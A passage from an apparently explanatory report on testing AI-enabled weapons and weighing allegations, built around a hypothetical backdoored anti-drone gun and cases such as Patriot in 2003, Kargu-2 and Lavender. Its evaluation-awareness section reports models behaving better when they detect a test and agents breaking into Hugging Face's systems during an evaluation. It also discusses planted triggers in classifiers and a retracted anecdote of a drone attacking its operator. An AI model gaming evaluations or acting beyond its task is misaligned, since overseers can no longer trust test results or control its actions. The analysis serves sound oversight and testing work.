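Suppose the gun has passed its 600 trials but isn't yet at the base, and a tester wants 5,400 more, which would take 270 days at 20 a day. If ten drones attack in that time and the base's existing defences stop six, waiting lets four through. If officials field the gun at once and it fails at the 0.75% bound for hostile drones, the expected number to get through is less than 0.1. Even at a failure rate of 3.4%, it is 0.34. The extra trials can't prevent enough failures to justify the wait.

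The answer is different for friendly aircraft, because there are many more of them. If 50 fly past each day and the gun's failure rate is at the 1.5% upper bound, it would wrongly try to engage three of them every four days. The true rate may be far lower, but 200 trials can't show that it is. Officials could reasonably field the gun straight away with automatic fire switched off, so that the crew has to approve each shot, while trials with friendly aircraft continue. The gun would respond somewhat more slowly to a sudden attack, but the base would get most of the protection sooner.

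Testers can also save time without losing evidence. CNAS recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash that would kill a pilot may cost only money if nobody is on board. Spreading the same number of flights over more scenes gives a lower bound on the failure rate, though each new scene takes time to set up.

The case for speed is therefore strongest as a reason not to repeat trials that are unlikely to change the decision, and weak as a reason to skip a short test that could. Flying ten marked drones at the gun would add at most a day, and if the gun did not fire on them, officials would know that an enemy could get past it by painting the same markings on its drones.

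## Why a system that passed its tests may behave differently in use

A test result describes one version of the gun, in conditions that testers chose, with a crew who knew it was a test. At the base, the weather and the enemy may be different, the crew may trust the gun more than they should, and the supplier may have changed the gun since the test. Some AI systems, though not the gun's network, may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

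### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If most of the hostile drones in the gun's training pictures were dark shapes against a bright sky, the network may rely on that contrast and miss the same drones against a dark hillside.

An anti-drone gun's failure rate can rise in use even if the gun was tested in every condition it encounters, because the mix of conditions can change. Suppose it misses 0.5% of hostile drones in clear air and 8% in fog. If 5% of the trials took place in fog, it missed about 0.9% of the drones in the trials. In a winter when 40% of attacks come in fog, it will miss 3.5%.

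An enemy can cause this kind of shift on purpose, without a saboteur inside the supplier, by repainting drones or by flying them in with the sun behind them or among a flock of birds. If one variation in 200 gets past the gun, an enemy trying variations at random would use about 200 drones on average to find one that works. At $500 each, that would cost $100,000, and the enemy could then use the same variation on every later drone. This assumes that the enemy can see which drones get through, and that a variation that works once will work again.

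To detect a shift, officials need pictures from the base. People can label a few hundred and compare the network's error rate in each condition with its rate in the trials. Engineers can also check which of the base's pictures have no close match in the test set. The network's confidence score is an unreliable sign of a shift, because networks often give high scores to pictures unlike any they were trained on.

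New conditions can also cause hardware problems. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. Equipment overheated in temperatures of up to about 43°C and drones lost contact behind hills, problems that retraining a network would not have solved. Soldiers had to control flights and restore links for systems that their makers called autonomous.

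### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each object on the radar and show it to the crew as an icon. The system also sends a coded signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode the crew decides whether to fire, while in automatic mode the system can fire unless the crew stops it.

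During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew, Fox News reports. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a third jet, an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The first jet lost was a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, returning to a base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They interrogated it by IFF, got no reply and fired. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The other jet was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according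 to The Register (2004).

Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the RAF's Board of Inquiry had found the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss: the battery had misidentified the aircraft. He also named the Tornado's IFF failure, the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and weak rules of engagement. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software had therefore correctly applied a specification that was wrong for that war.

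US Central Command also investigated. It blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators suspected a power fault in the IFF, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. But Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors identified by the board, and the IFF was only one of them. Five of the others concerned the Patriot's criteria, rules, procedures, isolation, and firing doctrine and training.

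The British account is more convincing, because the Army had reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would not identify themselves. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), earlier exercises and tests in the region had shown that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low". A real missile never answers an IFF signal either, so the crew could not tell from silence whether they were looking at a missile or a friendly aircraft.

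The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. Its task force found that the batteries had too much autonomy and that operators should have been more involved in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The task force also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly (Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

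In these findings, "autonomous" can describe a battery working alone or a machine firing by itself. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating autonomously because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. It was working alone, without data from other units, and its crew launched the missile. The Army briefing warned against both arrangements, advising units to run Patriot manually and to avoid autonomous fire units.

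Switching to manual would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because a person had made the decision to fire. The newly trained crew had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and little else to check the symbol against. A label that is nearly always right can also mislead people when real attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery, the computer labels one in 500 of them as a missile, and the enemy fires one real missile, which the computer labels correctly. The crew will see three missile symbols, two of them for friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only that the computer is right more than 99% of the time will probably fire at all three.

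John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. They are also hard to see in a technical test. To find them, investigators need the mode settings, a recording of the screen, the messages the crew received and the crew's training records.

### Changes after approval

A network with fixed weights will give the same picture the same label a year later, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between computers. But the camera, the software that prepares its pictures, the threshold for firing and the crew's habits can all change in that time.

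The most obvious change is an update to the weights. Suppose the old and new networks each make 20 mistakes on the same 1,000 pictures, but only five of the mistakes are the same. The score hasn't changed, but the update has introduced 15 new mistakes, and some of what the crew learned about the old network's weak spots is now wrong. Engineers look for such changes with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version. These can take months. The Army began a user test of one Patriot software build in May 2012 and finished it in January 2013 with a second regression test, according to DOT&E. If the gun's supplier sends new weights every month, testers can't spend eight months on each set, but they can run the new network on all the saved pictures overnight and then run flight tests of the cases where its answers changed.

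A change in a data feed can disable a weapon even when an engineer inspecting the weapon would find nothing wrong with it. In an interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, co-host Justin McIntosh said that someone in the United States had slowed Starshield, a government-contracted satellite service, so much that Ukraine's interceptors stopped working. The analyst Michael Kofman confirmed that Starshield was the service affected.

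Users can also give a system a new task without telling those who approved it. The gun might label hard-to-identify birds as hostile and leave the operator to reject them, which is tolerable for defending a base. If intelligence staff then use its log to count enemy drones, their count will be too high.

Richard and colleagues note that AI agents are harder to keep track of because a new prompt template, a new tool or the agent's memory can change its behaviour. In one of their invented scenarios, an agent that maintains a picture of shipping passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over the watch can't tell how far to trust the picture. In another, an agent reorders a unit's priorities. It may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output would look the same in both cases.

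For a system with fixed weights, replaying old inputs is a good way to find out what changed. If engineers run last winter's saved camera data through the gun today and the labels differ from the log, something in the software or weights has changed. If the labels match, the engineers should look at the camera, the surroundings and the crew. Replaying an agent's work would also require a copy of its memory and everything it read at the time.

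### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to break a rule. Training can strengthen this recognition, because a model that infers how it will be graded may score better.

In an experimental training run reported in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. They also reported that month that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so a good test result may overstate how well a model will behave in use. The 20.6% figure shows how often the reasoning mentioned testing, not how often models cheat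 on tests. A model can mention a test and behave normally, or recognise one without writing it down.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can do more than notice it is being tested. Richard and colleagues cite failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluation programmes, which the companies disclosed in July. Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. One incident doesn't give a rate that can be compared with the 20.6%.

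These findings don't carry over to the gun's image classifier. It labels each picture but can't remember earlier ones or reason about why someone is showing them to it. It could still respond to something that appears only on the test range, such as orange safety tape on the target drones, but that would be distribution shift or a planted trigger. Ordinary code can also detect a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the pattern of an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running.

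The findings matter for a language model that ranks targets at a headquarters, though its rates could differ greatly from those in Apollo's tests. Testers could mix real past requests with invented ones and see whether the model treats them differently. They could also remove the clues that it is being tested one at a time, or compare the model's answers in trials with its answers to similar requests in the headquarters' logs.

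### What logs must record

Officials can investigate any of these causes much more easily if the system keeps a full log.

| The gun's log should record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights and software, and all settings | Whether someone changed the system after approval |
| Camera and radar data for every tracked object | Whether conditions differ from the trials, and what a replay would show |
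| The network's label and score | Whether the network or a later step caused the fault |
| The mode, the operator's screen and every command, with times | What the crew knew and did |
| The orders in force | Whether the gun was meant to fire |
| What the object turned out to be | Whether the gun was right |

The log has to include objects the gun did not fire at, because the engineer's allegation is about a shot the gun never fires. The last row is the hardest to fill in, because someone has to find out afterwards what the object was. An agent's log would also need to record the sources the agent consulted and the contents of its memory. Richard and colleagues find that current monitoring is better at tracking changes in data than at tracking changes in how agents behave.

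### Detecting a changed failure rate

A monitor compares recent errors with the number officials expected. Suppose the network mislabelled 1% of objects in the trials, and staff at the base now check the labels of 200 objects each week. They should expect about two errors a week but will sometimes see four or five by chance. They therefore have to decide how many errors in a week should raise an alarm.

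| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 2% | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 6 errors | 14 months | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 8 errors | 19 years | 20 weeks | 3.9 weeks |

Setting the alarm at six errors would be sensible for the gun, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Staff can detect small rises sooner by keeping a running total of errors above the expected number, instead of restarting the count each Monday.

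This works because birds and friendly aircraft pass the base all the time. Hostile drones are much rarer. If ten attack in nine months and the gun stops them all, its true failure rate against them could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The base can get more data by flying a target drone past the gun every day, with the gun set to track without firing. Someone has to be responsible for all this, and some officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would be.

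### Why combat results are hard to score

When a gun destroys an object in combat, there may be too little wreckage to show what it was. If a drone crashes short of the fence, the cause may be the gun, a jammer or a flat battery. Drones that passed unseen do not appear in the results.

Comparisons between systems can also mislead, because commanders don't assign systems at random. If a commander sends the better of two guns to the harder sector and each faces 100 attacks, the better gun may stop fewer of them.

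| | Easy attacks stopped | Hard attacks stopped | All attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun A, quiet sector | 76 of 80 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 86% |
| Gun B, hard sector | 20 of 20 (100%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 68% |

Gun B is better against both kinds of attack, but an official who saw only the last column would buy gun A.

The score also depends on what people count. The Defense Science Board called Patriot a "substantial success" in Iraq, where it appears to have shot down nine ballistic missiles. It also shot down two friendly jets, which make up nearly a fifth of the eleven objects.

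### Project Agincourt

DoD now plans to rely much more on results from exercises and combat. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced that the department would use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous systems and decide which to expand, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Autonomous Warfare Command will do this work, and Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare it. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. They will measure success by how quickly a solution to a battlefield problem is fielded (Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

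Combat can expose shifts that no test range would reproduce, because the enemy adapts, the crews are tired and the conditions are real. Exercises and competitions can catch many common faults first. Buying a few of each system, then more of the ones that work, also limits the damage from a bad choice.

Combat is a poor way to find rare or dangerous faults, and the published plans include no method for scoring a system's performance in it. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. The milestones Vincent lists from the 30 November memo cover guidance to the force, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. A target based on speed also gives staff a reason to skip the slow work of finding out what the gun hit.

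It also matters who judges the tests. National Law Review names a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, so the same people may both field a system and judge it. The Senate committee's draft defence act would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Many cheap drones may not count as major programmes, so the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) may never see their test plans.

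DoD could fix much of this by publishing the scoring rules before a system goes into action, counting wrongful engagements as well as kills, and giving the logs to reviewers who don't work for the unit or the supplier. Even then, if the engineer is right, the gun's combat record could stay perfect until an enemy used the marking.

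## How to assess an allegation

The officials who approved the gun receive the engineer's report as one sentence: the latest version of the network keeps the gun from firing on drones with a certain marking. An investigator can learn a lot within a day by asking a few questions in the right order, mostly without touching the gun.

### From a sentence to a test

The investigator first has to find out what the engineer is claiming. The sentence describes a behaviour, but people who hear it will probably add that somebody planted the behaviour and that the supplier knew. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false. The investigator should also ask which marking, version and conditions the engineer means. If the answer is "a white triangle on the left wing, since the August update", it is easy to list what people would observe if the claim were true. The new network would label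 marked drones as friendly, the old one would not, and the gun's log since August might include marked drones that the gun tracked and let pass. A claim such as "the network can't be trusted" is too vague to test this way, so the investigator would have to ask what the engineer saw.

The next step is to establish how the engineer knows. Someone who watched the network mislabel a marked drone is a better source than someone who heard about it from a colleague. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), the directive that governs American intelligence analysis, lists factors that affect a source's quality, including access, expertise, motivation, possible bias, the age of the information and possible deception. Deception matters here because an enemy who wanted the gun switched off would gain from a convincing false report. Motive matters less if the engineer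 brings evidence. A grudge against the supplier is a reason to doubt an unsupported claim, but examiners can test a file of weights whatever the engineer's motive for handing it over.

The investigator then looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer, and for innocent explanations that fit the same facts. The network may have learned the marking by accident. Or the supplier's security team may have planted a harmless backdoor in a copy of the network to test its examiners, and the engineer came across that copy. In that case, an honest and well-placed engineer would be right that the file contains a backdoor but wrong to conclude that the gun has it too.

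| What the investigator checks | Planted trigger in the gun | Rule learned by accident | Engineer saw a test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gun's network label marked drones as friendly? | Yes, if the description is right | Yes | No |
| Do many training pictures of friendly drones show the marking? | Perhaps not | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Does the gun's file match the one that officials reviewed? | Either | Yes | Yes |
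| Does the security team have a record of a test copy? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

The most useful check is quick and would give a different result depending on which explanation is true. Comparing the files takes minutes. Pasting the marking onto pictures of drones takes perhaps a day, and it can distinguish the test copy explanation from the other two, but not those two from each other. Reading the engineer's personnel file is also quick, but the file would probably look much the same in all three cases.

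The investigator should copy the gun's files and logs before telling the supplier about the allegation, in case someone at the supplier replaces them. The supplier still deserves a chance to answer. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of the arms embargo on that country, gives a sensible rule in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel normally offers the people it names a chance to reply, but it may hold back if this would endanger a source or cut off the panel's access to one.

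### Updating the probability

The investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine these pieces of evidence. They start with the odds they would have given, before anyone reported the claim, that it was true. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The numbers for the gun are invented. Suppose one network in 1,000 has a fault like this, and engineers report half of the real faults but also wrongly report 1% of the sound guns, by mistake or out of malice. A report is then 50 times more likely if the fault exists. Among 100,000 such guns, 100 would have the fault, and officials would receive 50 true reports and 999 false ones. The chance that a given report is true is 50 in 1,049, or about 4.8%. In odds, this is 1 to 999 multiplied by 50, which is 50 to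 999.

The investigator now compares the gun's file with the reviewed one. Suppose a mismatch is ten times more likely if the claim is true, and a match is half as likely. A mismatch then raises the probability to about 33% (odds of 500 to 999), and a match lowers it to about 2.4% (odds of 25 to 999). A match changes the probability much less because it can't rule out a trigger planted before the review.

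The ratio of 10 would be wrong in some cases. If the change log shows an approved update in August, the files should differ, and the mismatch is hardly evidence of anything. If the engineer made the report because the files differed, the investigator has already counted the mismatch as part of the report and should not count it again.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting point.

| Chance before the report | After the report | Report, and files differ | Report, and files match |
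|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 83% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 98% | 74% |

Raising the starting figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has almost the same effect as finding a mismatch, since each multiplies the odds by about ten. Two officials who agree about all the evidence can therefore reach different conclusions, and it would help them to notice that they disagree about the starting figure. Nobody has counted the hidden functions in military image classifiers, so any starting figure is a judgement. An honest investigator would show the decision-maker two or three rows of the table and explain what would justify each. For example, evidence that a hostile state had recruited one of the supplier's staff might justify the third row.

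The arithmetic is most useful for choosing what to do next. Suppose the files differ, so the probability is 33%, and examiners paste the marking onto pictures of hostile drones. If the network now classifies the drones as friendly, the engineer is right about the behaviour and the examiners don't need the formula. If the labels don't change, and this test would miss a real trigger one time in five, the ratio is about 0.2 and the probability falls to about 9%. That is still far higher than before the report, so flying painted drones past the gun would be a reasonable next step.

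### Why a copied report adds nothing

Suppose three newspapers print the engineer's allegation the next morning, with the engineer as their only source. They would have printed the story on the engineer's word whether or not it was true, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 4.8%.

If a second engineer found the fault without having heard of the first report, and the second report also had a ratio of 50, the odds would be 2,500 to 999 and the probability about 71%. An official who treated a copied report as an independent one would also arrive at 71%, which is 15 times the correct figure.

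Many second reports are only partly independent of the first. A colleague may have heard the rumour, looked at some results and thought they fitted. If the investigator gives that report a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises from 4.8% to about 13%. To judge how independent two people are, the investigator can interview them separately and ask each how they first learned of the fault. If both make the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong date for the update, one account probably came from the other.

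### Rules for making and receiving a report

Officials can look into an allegation without reaching 33%, or even 4.8%. American rules set low thresholds for protecting the person who reports and for passing the report on. How much evidence officials need to restrict the gun is a separate question.

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code would protect the engineer. It forbids reprisals against employees of defence contractors and subcontractors for disclosing information that they *reasonably believe* is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include gross mismanagement of a defence contract, a violation of law related to the contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Courts generally ask whether a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew could have reached the same conclusion, so the engineer can be wrong and still have protection. Protection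 also depends on whom the engineer tells. The law lists recipients such as members of Congress, inspectors general and the DoD staff who oversee the contract, but not journalists.

An official shouldn't treat this protection as a sign that the claim is true. "Reasonable belief" depends on what the engineer could sensibly conclude from the information available in one job at the supplier, and the investigator can examine more evidence than that.

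A different threshold applies to possible violations of the law of war. Under DoD Directive 2311.01 (version dated 2 July 2020), an incident is reportable if a commander or other responsible official determines from credible information that it may involve such a violation. They do not have to conclude that a violation took place. Information is credible if a reasonable commander would think it accurate enough to justify further review, given the reliability of the source and any evidence for or against it.

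The engineer's allegation would probably not meet this definition, because a gun that lets a hostile drone through hasn't attacked anyone unlawfully. The allegation should go to the contracting officer, the inspector general and counterintelligence staff. If the same gun fired on a medical helicopter, the commander would have to report the incident even if a fault in the network seemed the most likely cause.

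Such thresholds only work if people use the current version. GAO found that US Africa Command might not know of every allegation it should pass to DoD's leadership because its policy contained outdated definitions of a "reportable incident". DoD also has a process to protect people from reprisal for reporting law-of-war allegations.

### What intelligence analysts mean by confidence

If intelligence analysts assess the engineer's claim, they have to follow *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203). The Director of National Intelligence approved it in January 2015 and again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive sets a range of probabilities for each term analysts may use to express likelihood.

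| Terms | Probability | Where the gun's figures fall |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Report alone (4.8%); report and matching files (2.4%) |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Files differ, but the pasted marking has no effect (9%) |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Report and differing files (33%) |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Two independent engineers (71%) |
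| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | |

For allegations like this one, the scale can hide how much a report has changed the probability of a fault. The report alone makes the fault nearly 50 times more probable, but the correct term is still "almost no chance", and a busy general who reads those words may drop the matter. Analysts can avoid this by giving the probability before and after the report alongside the term.

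Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how well supported a judgement is, given the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An acceptable assessment of the gun might read: "It is unlikely that the network has the trigger. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it relies on one source and on estimated ratios."

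But the directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, reports that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products. The paper suggests that the agencies could clarify the levels, rebuild them, replace them or keep them as they are, and calls for more study before they choose.

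The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them, and after the invasion nobody found the weapons. The National Intelligence University describes a 1976 experiment at the Defense Intelligence Agency in which analysts gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and their confidence in their sources as a letter. The agency dropped the system, which seems a pity, because an official would learn more about the engineer's claim from "33%, D" than from "moderate confidence", provided everyone knew what the D meant.

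An official who receives an assessment of the gun with a confidence level should ask what that level depends on. If confidence is low because nobody has yet compared the files, somebody can do that within hours, but waiting for a better assessment may be pointless if the only person who knows the answer has left the country.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Real allegations are usually less clear-cut than the engineer's, and the public often sees only part of the evidence. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into that target. In 2021 it became famous as perhaps the first autonomous weapon to hunt people.

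The story comes from a few sentences in the UN Panel of Experts' 548-page report. They describe the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged convoys and retreating troops. It added that these systems were programmed to be able to attack targets with no data link to an operator.

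Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers. It added that, "if confirmed", this would probably be the first known use of such a weapon to kill. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* said that the drone may have killed people without anyone being consulted first.

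The panel's wording supports much less than that. The "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys. The second sentence describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but they may have had one when they attacked. The panel gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph were apparently among Haftar's air-defence systems. News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a copy of a New York Times article, notes that the report did not say whether anyone was hurt.

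There is good evidence for one part of the claim, that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. The panel lists it among weapons that Turkey transferred there in breach of the embargo, and says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. Live Science reports that people found the remains of one in Libya. But wreckage can show that a weapon was present without showing who or what chose its target.

The panel supports its whole discussion of the fighting with one footnote, which cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader can't tell which of these, if any, supports the sentence about autonomy. Under its own methods, the panel can use social media as evidence only with independent or technical corroboration. In the same methods, it describes the standard of proof for alleged war crimes as "reasonable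 grounds to believe" and, two lines later, as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a very different standard. The panel doesn't state how sure it was that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone by itself.

The panel got little help from Turkey, which answered three of its 11 letters in the year to February 2021. The panel wrote twice to Turkey's defence procurement agency and received no reply. Its lists of the companies it contacted do not include STM. The United Nations declined the New York Times's request for comment on the report.

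An official could reasonably call it almost certain that Kargu-2s reached Libya, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one of them selected and attacked a person without an operator's decision. Recordings from the control station might settle this, because they would show whether an operator was watching and what commands the drone received. The International Committee of the Red Cross's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a commentary that quotes the original passage in full, so anyone who read it there would have seen the "or".

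### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in the United Kingdom, and the society published a summary on its website. In the summary, as PolitiFact recounts it, Hamilton described a simulated test of a drone that had to destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving the final order. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it attacked the communication tower the operator was using.

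On 1 June DroneXL (2023) repeated the story, including the words "It killed the operator", and reassured readers that nobody had been harmed outside the simulation. Many other outlets and social media users also shared the story.

The next day the society added a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the Air Force had run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose.

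Hamilton looked like an excellent source because he ran AI testing and was speaking against his employer's apparent interest. But his job only made it likely that he could have seen such a test, and nobody seems to have asked whether he had. A real simulation would have had a date, a software version, a report and a team of engineers, and a journalist could have asked for any of these before publishing.

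The Air Force's denial is fairly weak evidence on its own, since an embarrassed organisation might deny a real test too. Hamilton's retraction matters more because every version of the story depended on his account. Once he withdrew it, the dozens of articles were no longer evidence that the test had happened. A suspicion that his superiors pressed him to retract is a reason to look for records of the test, but it can't replace them.

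The remaining idea is that a badly chosen training goal could lead a machine to attack the person supervising it. Engineers can sensibly test for that, but the idea is not evidence that any Air Force drone has behaved this way.

### Lavender in Gaza

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the article, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why it had chosen someone. One officer said people acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man (Longreads (2024)). The article also alleged that the army had authorised killing more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a person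 it considered a senior Hamas official (The Washington Times (2024)).

The journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. This is much better evidence than a conference anecdote, because six insiders who describe the same practice are less likely to be mistaken than one. However, outsiders can't tell how far the officers had discussed it with each other, and one journalist chose which parts of their accounts to use. The Guardian published its own story, but +972 had shared the accounts with it, according to Fortune (2024). The Guardian's editors could check whether the accounts were coherent and credible, which adds some support, but their story relied on the same six officers.

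Some supporting evidence does not depend on the six officers. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) identifies the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 as the author of a 2021 book that argued for a machine able to generate thousands of potential targets. In November 2023, the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The book and the army's statement both make it more likely that the army had such software, but they provide almost no evidence of how carefully people checked its output.

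Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army rejected the allegation in its reply to the Guardian. The army said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database can store scores that a trained model has produced, so "AI system" and "database" could describe the same software. The army described its rules and the officers described what people did, so both could be accurate if analysts were required to check names and spent 20 seconds on each check. To refute the allegation, the army would have to show how long the checks took and how often analysts rejected a name.

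It is reasonable to accept that the army used software to help identify suspected militants, since both sides describe something similar. The claim that the army checked the results very lightly has serious support from insiders, but no public records confirm it. The figure of 20 seconds has less support, because one officer was describing his own habit, not an average across the army.

If the officers are right, the fault lies mainly in how commanders chose to use Lavender, and examining its weights would probably not reveal it. An examiner could find that the network worked as its designers intended. To settle the allegation, an investigator would need the approval times for a random sample of targets, the orders in force on those days, and the names that analysts rejected. If these records exist, the army would have them.

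## What acting and waiting cost

Suppose the investigator puts the chance that the engineer is right at 33%. The commander still has to decide what to do with the gun tonight, and that depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false claim and how much from ignoring a true one.

### What a false alarm costs

| Cost of acting on a false claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Protection lost while the system is off | Good, from a British helicopter fleet that sat in storage |
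| Money and time for a replacement, which may be riskier | Good, from the same fleet |
| Harm to the supplier | Weak, since buyers kept ordering F-35s after the "kill switch" claims |
| Less willingness to disclose faults | Indirect, from air traffic control |
| Weaker response to the next alarm | Mixed |
| An opening for enemy rumours | One wartime case |

Suppose the commander turns the gun off for 30 days during the investigation. If ten drones attack every 270 days and the base's other defences stop six of them, the base can expect about 1.1 drones to attack during the shutdown and an average of 0.44 to get through. A properly working gun that misses 0.75% of drones would reduce that average to under 0.01. The shutdown therefore adds a little under half a drone strike on average.

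Turning the gun off would be a poor response even if the engineer is right that it spares marked drones, because it still stops all the others. A shutdown removes the danger when a gun allegedly fires at friendly aircraft, but when it allegedly fails to fire, officials need to add another defence, such as a sentry with a hand-operated weapon.

A supplier can lose sales and reputation, and a later correction may not reach every customer. The US government's exclusion of Claude from defence systems in 2026 imposed costs on its developer, Anthropic, and on Anthropic's customers, whether or not the decision was justified.

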